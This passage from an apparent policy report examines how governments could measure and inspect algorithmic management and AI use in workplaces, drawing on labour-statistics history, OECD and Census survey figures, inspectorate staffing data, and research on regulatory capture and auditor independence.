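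Arthur Bowley, a statistician at the London School of Economics, showed in 1912 that investigators could learn about a whole town by visiting a small part of it. In Reading he marked buildings at regular intervals in a local directory and aimed to visit about one working-class household in twenty. This kept investigators from choosing the houses, though the selection was not strictly random. He got usable information from 622 households, and about a fifth of them were below his poverty line. The formula that inspectors would use to plan random visits gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. Visiting every working-class household would have cost about twenty times as much and would hardly have changed the conclusion.

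### Bureaus that collect facts and enforce nothing

Massachusetts opened its Bureau of Statistics of Labor in 1869 after lobbying by reformers Wendell Phillips and George McNeill, according to Mass Moments' *Massachusetts Bureau of Labor Statistics is Established*. The bureau had to report every year on the "commercial, industrial, social, educational, and sanitary" condition of working people, according to SNAC's *Massachusetts. Bureau of Statistics*. McNeill became deputy to its first chief, Henry Oliver, and one of their studies found that at least 25,000 children in the state were growing up with little or no schooling. Mass Moments gives the bureau part of the credit for an 1874 law that limited factory work by women and children.

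Many people, however, regarded the bureau as an arm of the labour movement. *Origins*, a chapter of the federal bureau's official history, describes a controversy that almost destroyed the state bureau. In 1873 the governor replaced Oliver with Carroll Wright, a patent attorney who had served two terms in the state senate, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Carroll D. Wright*. Wright had no ties to the labour reformers. He later told the US Senate that he ran the bureau "as a scientific office, not as a Bureau of agitation or propaganda", although he still made recommendations when he thought the facts supported them. Within ten years of his appointment, twelve more states had set up bureaus.

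Union leaders then campaigned for a federal bureau. Samuel Gompers wanted one so that Congress could no longer claim not to know how workers lived. Senator Morgan of Alabama objected to an "inquisition" into people's affairs. The act of 1884 was a compromise that let the new bureau gather facts but gave it limited funds and no enforcement power. Terence Powderly, who led the Knights of Labor, the largest union body of the day, brought President Arthur more than 1,500 petitions supporting his own appointment as commissioner. Arthur chose Wright, whom one report to the president had described as "Not a labor man. Excellent statistician."

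Wright could not make anyone answer his questions. In Massachusetts he had found that mailed forms often came back incomplete or not at all, so he came to rely on agents who visited employers and copied figures from their books. He promised employers that the bureau would not publish their names beside their answers. The federal bureau did the same, and most of its surveys still rely on voluntary answers and a promise of confidentiality.

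Governments studying AI at work would gain from both a confidential survey and the inspectorate's own compulsory questionnaire. The questionnaire gives inspectors names and addresses. The survey can't, because employers would stop answering candidly if a statistics bureau passed their replies to inspectors. But it can show how inaccurate the questionnaire is. If 30 per cent of employers tell the bureau that software sets their staff's shifts, and only 20 per cent of a similar sample tell the inspectorate, then about a third of the employers with such software are probably hiding it from inspectors or don't think it counts.

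A survey can be compulsory and still keep answers confidential. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out that Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to complete surveys. They warn that voluntary schemes can be biased towards the companies most willing to share data. Wright's reform did not end political pressure on statistics offices, as President Trump's dismissal of the federal bureau's commissioner in 2025 showed.

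### The OECD's survey of managers

The most detailed international figures on algorithmic management come from a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises the results. Interviewers asked the managers whether their firms provided any of 15 kinds of software for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) adds from the full paper that Ipsos interviewed the managers between June and August 2024 and that they answered for workplaces with at least 20 people.

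Ninety per cent of the American firms used at least one of the 15 tools, compared with 79 per cent of the European firms and 40 per cent of the Japanese firms. The American and European firms differed much more in what they used the tools for than in whether they used them.

| Use of software | United States | Four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 tools | 90% | 79% |
| Rewarding good performance | 83% | 13% |
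| Tracking the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Sanctioning poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Monitoring the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% |

In Japan, 1 per cent of firms used software to sanction workers. The country figures for sanctions come from Stan's article, but their unweighted average across the six countries is 14 per cent, which matches the overall figure in the OECD's summary.

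The American figures may be too high. More than three quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, and some may have said yes to everything. The OECD's definition is broad enough to include software that only collects data about workers. Still, these effects would have to be extreme to raise the figure from 4 per cent to 67.

European law restricts this kind of software more, and Stan's headline attributes the gap to it. But European managers may also dislike automatic discipline, or works councils may have blocked it. The OECD mentions attitudes and consultation as well as regulation, and a single survey cannot separate these explanations. The OECD could learn much more by repeating the survey after a country changes its law and comparing the results with those from countries that have not changed theirs.

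Nearly two thirds of the managers who used the software had at least one worry about it. The most common, at 28 per cent, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. An inspectorate could use answers like these to decide what to ask about first.

### Official figures on AI use

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Each round goes to 200,000 businesses, and about 20,000 replied to each of the last four rounds of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Because about nine in ten businesses didn't reply, the estimates could be far off if firms that use AI are more or less likely to reply than other firms.

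The Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice in a year. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10 per cent of firms said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 17 or 18 per cent. By early October 2026 it was 24.6 per cent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The comparable figures therefore rose by about two fifths, though joining the two series would suggest that AI use had more than doubled in about a year. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The form explains that this was formerly called AI, but some respondents may still think the term excludes ordinary tools such as scheduling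 software.

A statistics office can avoid such breaks by asking a random half of its sample the old questions and the other half the new ones for a few rounds. It can then measure how much of any change comes from the wording.

Official figures also depend on whether they count firms or workers. Allen compares three American surveys from late 2025. In the Census survey, 18 per cent of firms used AI. In a household survey, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In a survey of executives, firms with AI employed 78 per cent of the labour force. Allen thinks the main reason is that big firms use AI more. Firms with at least 250 staff make up 0.9 per cent of American firms but employ about 56 per cent of workers. Suppose that 80 per cent of these firms use AI and 20 per cent of the rest do. Then

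0.009 × 80 + 0.991 × 20 ≈ 21

per cent of firms use AI, but those firms employ

0.56 × 80 + 0.44 × 20 ≈ 54

per cent of workers.

This explains only part of the gap between the actual surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's survey by employment, which raises its figure from 18 per cent to only 32. The remaining 46-point gap with the executives' figure must come from something else, such as the wording of the questions, which firms chose to reply, or executives wanting to seem up to date.

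None of these surveys measures algorithmic management. Davis (2024), in *We Need Better Data on Workplace AI*, complained that American data concentrated on AI that produces goods and services and neglected AI that manages people. He wanted the Census Bureau to ask the 300,000 firms in its Annual Business Survey about AI used for managing people. The broader question of November 2025 would include hiring software, but a firm that answers yes might only be using AI to write advertisements. Sales and marketing is the most common use, at 52 per cent of the firms that have adopted AI.

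### What workers and employers each say

European governments have better data on workers. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) compares eight surveys for Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions. Estimates vary widely with the question. In the European Working Conditions Survey of 2024, interviewers asked 36,644 people how far "a computer programme" set their working hours, among other things. In the EU countries, 10 per cent said it did so to a large or some extent. The AIM-WORK survey asked 70,316 people about systems that worked with little or no human input, and 24 per cent said that one allocated their working time.

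The EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, has asked employers and workers almost the same question. In 2024, 9 per cent of more than 41,000 workplaces reported using machines or computers to allocate tasks, working time or shifts automatically. In 2025, 27 per cent of EU workers said their organisation did this. Large employers could account for much of the difference, as they do in the United States. Riso and colleagues also suspect that employers under-report. Workers may over-report, since a rota on a phone looks automatic even if a manager typed it in.

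UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management* reports that 34 per cent of the workers it surveyed could not say whether their workplace had algorithmic management tools. UNI Europa is a union federation and most of its respondents worked in technology and telecommunications, so the figure might be higher among cleaners and warehouse staff. The best way to compare workers' and managers' accounts is to survey both at the same workplace. Britain's Workplace Employment Relations Study did this in 2011 with about 2,700 managers and 22,000 of their employees. A new version could show whether workers fail to notice the software or managers fail to report it.

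Surveying both managers and workers also makes claims about consultation easier to interpret. Managers surveyed by the OECD said that almost two thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives about algorithmic management. TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, points out in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that these consultations mostly involved managers.

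Surveys of workers are most useful for harms that workers can feel. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) groups respondents to the AIM-WORK survey by the kinds of software they worked under. About 7 per cent had their location tracked and their work directed by algorithms, mostly in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics. This group reported more stress and less autonomy. Another 9 per cent, many of them in finance and insurance, had their activity monitored and their performance scored by software, but their working conditions did not differ significantly. This does not prove that tracking software causes stress, since stressful sectors may buy more of it. But it suggests that a legislature should worry about warehouses before banks, which it could not have learned from complaints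 alone.

### Job losses

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports the results. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 per cent said AI had increased employment and 2.6 per cent said it had reduced it. Two years later the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 per cent, and 95.7 per cent reported no change. These are presumably percentages of firms that used AI, since only about 5 per cent of all firms did in the first winter.

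These answers cannot show how many jobs AI has created or destroyed. If 23 firms in every thousand hired one person each and 20 firms dismissed fifty each, the survey would show slightly more increases than decreases, even though a net 977 jobs had been lost. Employers may also overlook the people they would have hired without AI.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years, but on average the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. Employees expected employment to rise by 0.5 per cent. If the executives are right, many workers will not anticipate the cuts, so a survey of workers would give poor early warning.

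In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI and how many positions they had left unfilled. New York State had already added a question about automation to the form that employers must file before mass layoffs. In the first months after that change, no employer gave automation as a reason.

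Employers decide what counts as AI-related, so a company that overhired might blame AI to impress investors, while one that fears bad publicity might blame the economy. Surveys would do better to ask for facts an outsider can check: which jobs the employer eliminated, what the people in them did, and what software it had introduced in the past year. Statisticians could then link the answers to payroll tax records, as Davis suggests, and compare employment at firms that adopted the software with employment at similar firms that did not. The Census Bureau plans to ask more about AI's economic effects, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026).

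### Data that workers gather

Workers can sometimes collect better data on their pay than any survey can, because they can get the records. The trip files that Uber drivers obtained are far more precise than the drivers' guesses at what they earn. But only 258 drivers took part, and they were volunteers with links to campaigners.

The number of drivers is the smaller problem. A random sample of 258 would estimate the share of drivers who had lost income to within about 6 points. Volunteers can be much further out. Suppose that 30 per cent of all drivers lost income after a change in pricing, and that they were three times as likely to hand over their data as the rest. Among the volunteers, the share who lost would be

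(0.3 × 3) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.56

or 56 per cent. Recruiting 25,000 volunteers in the same way would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error.

Volunteers' data are more reliable for showing how a change to a system affects a given person. In 2020, after the American delivery company Shipt changed its pay formula, about 200 people who shopped for its customers sent screenshots of their pay to an automated text service that a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built with them. Roughly four in ten were earning less than they would have under the old formula. That share can't be generalized to all Shipt workers, but the data did show that the new formula cut some people's pay, which Shipt's own average would not have revealed.

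Unions and research groups also run their own surveys. FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's centre-left parties, published a large survey of Swedish warehouse workers. Workers under more algorithmic control reported less autonomy, less trust and heavier workloads. Here too, the software may not be the cause, because the worst-run warehouses may have bought the most of it.

A public body could remove most of the selection bias by choosing workers at random. An inspectorate could pick 500 drivers from a platform's records and ask each for permission to obtain their data, or use its own powers to obtain the records without names. It could then run the campaigners' analysis on this sample. If the results matched the volunteers' results, it could trust the volunteers' data for years or cities its own sample did not cover.

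The best source for each harm depends mainly on whether the victims know about it and who else keeps a record.

| Harm | Best source on how common it is | Check it against | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Household survey | Employers' reports, hospital and compensation records | Slow damage that nobody connects with work |
| Wrong pay | Payroll records matched to scanner or clock times at randomly chosen workplaces | Workers' payslips and data requests | Work that leaves no electronic trace |
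| Discrimination in hiring | Applicant records from employers and providers | Test applications, survey of job seekers | People who never saw the advertisement |
| Unfair dismissal | Survey of people who recently left jobs, drawn from payroll or benefit records | Logs of alerts and managers' approvals | People who resigned before dismissal |
| Stress | Yearly survey of workers with unchanged questions | Sick leave and staff turnover | Workers who have already quit |
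| Lost jobs | Payroll tax records linked to a business survey | Employers' disclosures | Jobs lost at competitors that did not adopt AI |

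## Staffing an inspectorate and keeping it independent

Officials need to be able to read the files to match payroll records to scanner times or trace people who have just lost their jobs. Governments employ few such people, and many of those who understand AI systems best work for the companies that build them, or expect to. Whoever sets up an AI inspectorate therefore has to think about staffing and capture together. Capture happens when a public body comes to favour the interests of those it oversees, or of anyone else with power over it.

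### How many inspectors governments have

The ILO convention requires a "sufficient" number of labour inspectors but gives no figure. The ILO's *Strategies and practice for labour inspection* (2006) suggests one inspector for every 10,000 workers in rich industrial countries and one for every 40,000 in the poorest. The ILO used this measure because it was the only one it could compare across countries. It is crude because an inspector can cover 10,000 workers in one car plant much faster than 10,000 workers in 2,000 cafés.

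The United States falls far short of the benchmark, which would call for 14,400 inspectors. The Labor Department's inspector general expected about 1,720 federal and state safety inspectors to cover 144 million workers in 2026, or one for every 84,000, according to SAFTENG's *OSHA faces significant challenges*. Counting officials who enforce wage law would add only several hundred. The number of OSHA's own inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026).

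The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, regularly calculates how long OSHA would need to visit every workplace once. The latest figure is 191 years, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. In the first edition, about 35 years ago, it was 84 years, according to ASSP's *10 facts about the state of workplace safety in the US*. The federation's other headline figure, 5 inspectors per million workers, is less useful. The inspector general's numbers come to about 12 per million, so the federation appears to have counted only federal inspectors but all workers, including those covered by state agencies.

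OSHA's output seems to have fallen by more than its staff. Early in 2026, US senators cited figures showing that OSHA had handled 35 per cent fewer cases than in the same period under earlier administrations. Its penalties came to $94 million, 47 per cent less than in comparable periods over 17 years, according to Insurance Journal's *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines* (2026). The senators asked whether OSHA had told its inspectors to do less. Earlier administrations also had more inspectors, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the drop came from a shortage of inspectors or a decision to do less.

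The Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, estimated in 2023 that the UK had 0.29 labour inspectors per 10,000 workers, less than a third of the benchmark. University of Glasgow's *New Fair Work Agency risks becoming a ‘toothless watchdog’, experts warn* (2026) summarises a briefing in which two law professors report that funding for the British bodies that enforce employment law has fallen by at least 58 per cent in real terms. The Institute of Employment Rights, which published the briefing, is close to the unions. The professors see no credible threat of an unannounced inspection in Britain at present. The Fair Work Agency's officers have powers of entry, so the threat depends largely on how many officers there are.

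EU governments had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that will enforce the AI Act, and many missed the deadline. Germany had no law in place by then. Ireland chose to spread the work over 15 existing bodies, including its Workplace Relations Commission, while Spain set up a new agency. Article 70 of the Act requires governments to give these authorities enough permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI, data protection and fundamental rights, and to tell the European Commission every two years what resources they have. The Act sets no minimum, so a government could appoint a handful of people and formally comply. A country that gives the job to its telecoms regulator will get officials who know software but have never inspected a warehouse, and one that gives it to its labour inspectorate will get officials who know workplaces but not software.

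### New York City adds analysts

DCWP, which enforced New York City's hiring law weakly, has since become the best example of what analysts can add. At the end of 2025 its labour office had 43 staff, including 13 investigators, 18 attorneys and seven people working on data and research, according to DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics*. That year the office received 734 complaints under the city's delivery worker laws, which include minimum pay for app-based couriers. It closed 83 investigations under those laws, 80 of them without a settlement, and recovered $204,000 for four workers.

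DCWP handled DoorDash, the largest American delivery app, differently. After dozens of couriers complained that the company paid them late or not at all, DCWP got detailed pay data and looked for the same violations among everyone who had delivered for DoorDash in the city. On 22 September 2026 the city announced a $131.5 million settlement, with more than $115 million going to over 260,000 workers (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers*, 2026). DoorDash admitted that it had "screwed up" but said the mistakes were not intentional (Wuthmann, *DoorDash to pay $131.5 million to delivery workers, admitting it ‘screwed up’*, 2026).

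Complaints alone would have missed most of this underpayment because most of the amounts were small. About 4,000 workers will get more than $5,000 each, and the average payment is about $440, but DoorDash puts the median at about $48. Under the settlement, a courier whom DoorDash owed $1,000 and never paid gets $3,000. If the same formula applied to the typical courier, the company had underpaid her by about $16, and few people would file a complaint over that amount even if they noticed.

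*NYC Announces Historic $115M DoorDash Settlement for 260,000 Delivery Workers* (2026) reports that DCWP's new Research and Analytics Division was at the forefront of the investigation and is still hiring data scientists. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* also credits the division with helping to recover the money. But the division does not deserve all the credit. A new commissioner, Samuel Levine, arrived in January from the Federal Trade Commission, where he had run consumer protection, and the investigators had a clear pay rule to check the data against. In 2025, without the division, the office had already won about $35 million from Starbucks, roughly four fifths of everything it recovered that year.

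In May 2026 DCWP had 409 staff but a budget for 561, according to *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026). The mayor's plan adds 181 posts by the 2029 financial year. The plan's first-year budget of about $78.5 million was less than the $85.5 million that the previous administration ended up giving the agency a year earlier, according to City & State's *Mamdani has placed DCWP front and center* (2026), although Levine called the plan the greatest investment in the agency's history. City councillors wanted $32 million more. They had kept passing laws for DCWP to enforce, which the speaker, who once ran the agency, said reaches "a breaking point".

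### What 400 visits would take

An inspectorate that wants to make the 400 visits in the earlier example, at five working days each, needs 2,000 days of inspectors' time. An inspector has about 260 weekdays in a year, and leave, public holidays, sickness and training take up perhaps 60 of them. So

400 × 5 / 200 = 10

inspectors could do it in a year. Five days covers the visit, the matching of records and the write-up.

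DCWP's figures provide a rough check on this. Its 13 investigators opened 477 investigations in 2025, or about 5.5 investigator-days each. But of the 471 investigations DCWP finished that year, it closed 365 administratively because the worker withdrew or stopped replying, the evidence was too weak, or it merged the case with another. If each of those took two investigator-days, the other 106 took about 18 each, not counting the lawyers' time.

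A visit that finds harm will probably take about 13 days more than one that finds none. In the example, 64 of the 400 visits found harm, which adds about 830 days of work, or four more inspectors. Sending a second inspector on one visit in ten requires one more, for a total of 15. At DCWP's ratio, 15 inspectors would need about eight analysts. With a few lawyers and office staff, the service would employ about 30 people. The new posts at DCWP cost about $99,000 each, so the service would cost about $3 million a year before rent and computers, or $7,500 a visit. That is about twice what OSHA paid per inspection in the 2000s.

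Thirty people making 400 visits a year between them would need 50 years to reach all 20,000 workplaces in the example, so they could not police a city. They could still tell a legislature how common each harm is, with only a small fraction of the staff that the ILO's benchmark implies for a city of that size.

The service also needs staff to maintain accurate records, a need that is easy to overlook when money is short. The inspector general found that between 2016 and 2020 an average of 59 per cent of American workplaces failed to send OSHA required injury reports, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). OSHA could not follow up because it could not tell which workplaces had to report.

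### Hiring from the companies that build the software

Governments that want AI experts usually have to hire them from AI companies, at lower pay. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models, recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine industries in which governments or private firms audit risky products. They estimated very roughly that public bodies in places the size of the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. They thought public bodies were more independent than private auditors but slower to shift resources.

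An AI inspectorate for workplaces might need only two or three people who can test a ranking model. Most of its work consists of comparing one set of records with another, which a payroll accountant or a former warehouse supervisor can learn to do. Consultants who install hiring or payroll software would be especially useful, because they know which settings customers get wrong. But they might be reluctant to embarrass a vendor who could hire them again.

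Traffic in the other direction is more common. The ILO noted that many successful inspectors had left for better pay and prospects in the private sector. The obvious worry is that an inspector will go easy on a future employer. Studies of other agencies point both ways:

- Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) studied patent examiners in the United States, who decide whether companies' inventions deserve protection. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have.
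- Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed more than 300 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the commission had generally been tougher than their colleagues, perhaps because winning big cases showed off their skill.

The difference may come from who sees the work. A commission lawyer argues in open court, where other law firms can watch, while a patent examiner decides largely alone, on a file that few outsiders read. An inspector deciding whether a vendor's log shows a fault is closer to the examiner, so the inspectorate should make that decision easier for others to see. Leniency becomes risky for the inspector if a second official can rerun the preserved log and get a different error rate.

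The ILO convention bars inspectors from having any direct or indirect interest in the businesses they supervise, which would cover shares in a software vendor. A new service could also bar inspectors from working for any company they have inspected until, say, two years after they leave. A longer ban on the whole industry would probably do more harm than good, because people with the right skills would not apply. The service should also assign inspections by lottery, so that inspectors cannot choose a company they hope to join.

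### Inspectors who get used to offences

Long contact with employers can change how inspectors enforce the law, even if no employer offers them a job. The sociologist W. G. Carson argued in *The Conventionalization of Early Factory Crime* (1979) that this happened to Britain's first factory inspectors. They found mill owners breaking the 1833 Act almost everywhere, and many of the offenders were wealthy and respected, so strict enforcement would have made criminals of much of a rising class. According to Carson, the inspectors came to prosecute only the few offenders they saw as wilful and to treat the majority's breaches as a normal part of running a mill. He thought this habit had lasted. His earlier study of 200 firms in south-east England in the 1960s counted about 3,800 offences in the inspectors' files, and the inspectors had chosen to prosecute in fewer than 2 per cent of their decisions.

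The historians Peter Bartrip and Paul Fenn replied in 1980, and again in *The Evolution of Regulatory Style in the Nineteenth Century British Factory Inspectorate* (1983), that the inspectors relied on persuasion because they had few resources. Four inspectors and fewer than twenty assistants had to cover more than 4,000 mills. Prosecuting someone took days of work and magistrates often imposed small fines, so persuasion got more mills to obey for each day spent.

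To illustrate their argument, suppose a visit with a warning takes one day and persuades 30 per cent of offending owners to comply, while a prosecution takes five days and makes 90 per cent of those convicted comply. Five days of warnings then bring an average of 1.5 mills into compliance, and one prosecution brings in 0.9. Prosecuting is better only if, for every five convictions, the news leads more than three other mills to comply. The inspectors may well have doubted that it would, and nobody knows whether they were right.

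Both accounts fit the same evidence, since captured and overworked inspectors will issue many warnings and prosecute few people. They can also be true together, because a shortage of inspectors is itself a political choice, and inspectors who cannot punish an offence may gradually stop seeing it as an offence.

A modern inspectorate could test whether its inspectors give warnings because they lack time. It could give a lighter workload to some inspectors, chosen by lottery, and see whether they refer more cases for enforcement. If they did not, a lack of time would be a poor explanation for the warnings. It could also compare how inspectors treat large and small employers that committed the same breach, because a lack of time gives inspectors no reason to be more lenient with the larger ones.

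Software strengthens the case for enforcement. If inspectors take one payroll vendor to court over a default setting, they may correct pay at thousands of its customers for less money than friendly visits would cost.

An inspectorate can cooperate with employers without being captured by them. Early American inspectors who could only ask for changes, such as Daniel McAbee in Indiana, still got real ones. According to the ILO, balancing legal sanctions with voluntary compliance is a continuing challenge that only experienced inspectors can meet, case by case. DCWP uses both approaches. In the summer before it announced the DoorDash settlement, its staff were visiting small businesses to help owners prepare for inspections.

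Cooperation with an employer becomes capture when it changes what the inspector records. An inspector who finds that a hospital deducted pay for breaks its nurses never took can reasonably give the hospital a month to repay them, but she should still record the breach and the number of nurses affected. If she leaves it out to keep the hospital friendly, the service's figures will be too low and the next inspector won't know about the breach. The safest practice would be to record the finding first and then choose the response under a published policy, so that lenient and strict inspectors produce the same statistics.

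Rotation is the usual remedy for familiarity, and there is some evidence for it. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories in 66 countries that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. They also reported fewer when the factory paid for the audit. Some of the first effect could be real improvement between visits, but capture would produce the same pattern. The drawback of rotation is that an inspector who already knows a company's software can work faster. Sending a new inspector with the old file every second or third visit would keep most of that knowledge.

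Publishing reports is an older safeguard. The British inspectors reported regularly to the Home Secretary, and the government printed their reports. Marx took much of his evidence on factories in *Capital* from them, and Carson, Bartrip and Fenn drew on them for much of the material in their argument. Historians can ask whether the inspectors were too soft only because the inspectors recorded what they saw and what they did about it.

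### Auditors who depend on their clients

Legislators often leave the checking to private auditors, as New York City did with hiring software, because this costs the government little. The best evidence on what goes wrong comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues also ran the experiment on choosing factories to inspect. The state requires heavily polluting plants to be audited yearly by a private firm. Until the researchers' audit experiment, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal emissions could expect to lose the client.

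In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe how they changed the arrangement with the state's regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. The other 240 carried on as before. Under the new rules:

1. the regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
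2. the auditor received a flat fee from a central fund;
3. independent engineers measured the same chimney or pipe again at a random selection of plants, soon after the auditor's visit;
4. in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were filling in a number that would pass. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the usual variation between plants. Most of the cut came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest audit.

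The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show whether random assignment would have worked without the second measurements. The flat fee was also higher than most plants had been paying, so some of the improvement may have come from auditors being able to afford real measurements. The experiment does show that rotation alone is not enough. Gujarat already limited how many years in a row an auditor could work for one plant, and the auditors lied anyway, presumably because the next client was choosing them too. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its audits.

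A city could run bias audits of hiring software in the same way. Employers would pay a fixed fee into a city fund, an official would choose each auditor by lot, and city staff would redo a fifth of the audits from the original applicant records. Redoing a fifth is enough to worry a dishonest auditor, because one who falsified three audits a year would have a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of having at least one redone within a year and an 87 per cent chance within three years.

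The city could also look for the Gujarat pattern in audits that employers have already published. If many ratios fall just above 0.8, the threshold below which a ratio raises suspicion, and few fall just below it, either employers are hiding bad results or someone is adjusting the good ones. The pattern would not show which, but the city's staff could use it to decide whose records to ask for first.

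Second checks of an auditor's work are harder for software than for smoke, because the vendor may replace its model before officials can repeat the test. The auditor would therefore have to keep a copy of the data and the version tested. Second checks also depend on the quality of the officials who do them, so a government cannot save money by leaving everything to auditors.

### Governments as a source of capture

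Governments have more ways to interfere with an inspectorate than employers do, because they appoint its head and fund it. Carroll Wright made the American labour statistics bureau respectable by staying out of politics. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, whom the Senate had confirmed by 86 votes to 8, and said without evidence that the numbers were "rigged".

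The revisions were large but had an ordinary cause. Some employers reply late, and the bureau updates its estimates when they do. The commissioner does not calculate the figures, and normally sees them only after the staff have finished. The law gives her a four-year term "unless sooner removed", so it did not protect her. The president first chose E. J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to replace her. Economists criticized the choice heavily, and the White House withdrew his name at the end of September. Career staff went on producing the figures, and there is no sign that anyone changed them to please the president. But an official who has seen a colleague lose her job over a revision may hesitate before publishing the next one.

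An AI inspectorate would revise its figures often, for example when it retrained its staff or corrected its list of employers. It should publish its schedule and method for revisions before the first figures come out, so that a minister cannot present a routine correction as a scandal. The statute should allow the head to be removed only for misconduct or neglect. In the United States even that limit may not protect the head, because the courts have been widening the president's power to dismiss officials.

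Budget cuts are a less visible way to the same end. President Trump proposed cutting OSHA by $50 million to $582 million, about 8 per cent, according to *Dire news today, April 28, on Workers Memorial Day* in People's World, a left-wing paper. *Republican budget worsens underfunding of worker protection agencies* (Poydock, 2026), in the same paper, reports that on 9 June 2026 the Republican majority on the House Appropriations Committee approved a 2027 budget that would cut several of these agencies. Committee approval is an early step, and Congress may spend more. But an agency that expects cuts stops hiring, and NIOSH's experience in 2025 showed that a government can stop an inspection programme without repealing any of the law behind it.

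Conditions on spending can distort an inspectorate's work even when its budget is safe. Every year Congress attaches a clause to OSHA's funding that stops it from inspecting most small employers in industries with few injuries. The inspector general warned in September 2026 that OSHA might have made nearly 500 such inspections in 14 months. OSHA reviewed 27 of the files, found that four met none of the exceptions, and attributed the other 23 to coding errors. A similar clause would make an AI inspectorate's random sample unrepresentative. It would exclude a six-person office with a biased hiring program, for example, and the published prevalence would describe only the employers that Congress allowed the inspectorate to visit.

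American law requires each department's inspector general to report every year on the department's worst management problems, and this safeguard has held up fairly well. President Trump dismissed the Labor Department's inspector general, Larry Turner, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others, but the office has continued to publish unflattering findings about OSHA, including the fall in the number of inspectors and the missing injury reports. A duty to publish on a fixed date seems to survive a change of leadership better than a duty to be independent, perhaps because outsiders can easily notice a missing report.

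A levy on employers or software vendors, paid whether or not inspectors find violations, would be a better way to fund the service than the fines it collects. Fines would free the service from the yearly budget. The DoorDash settlement brought in more than $16 million in penalties and costs, enough to run the 30-person service for about five years. But a service funded by fines would have a reason to pursue large employers that can pay and neglect small ones, and employers would have grounds to call its findings self-interested. A levy would still work only if the legislature did not divert the money.

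### Unions and campaigners

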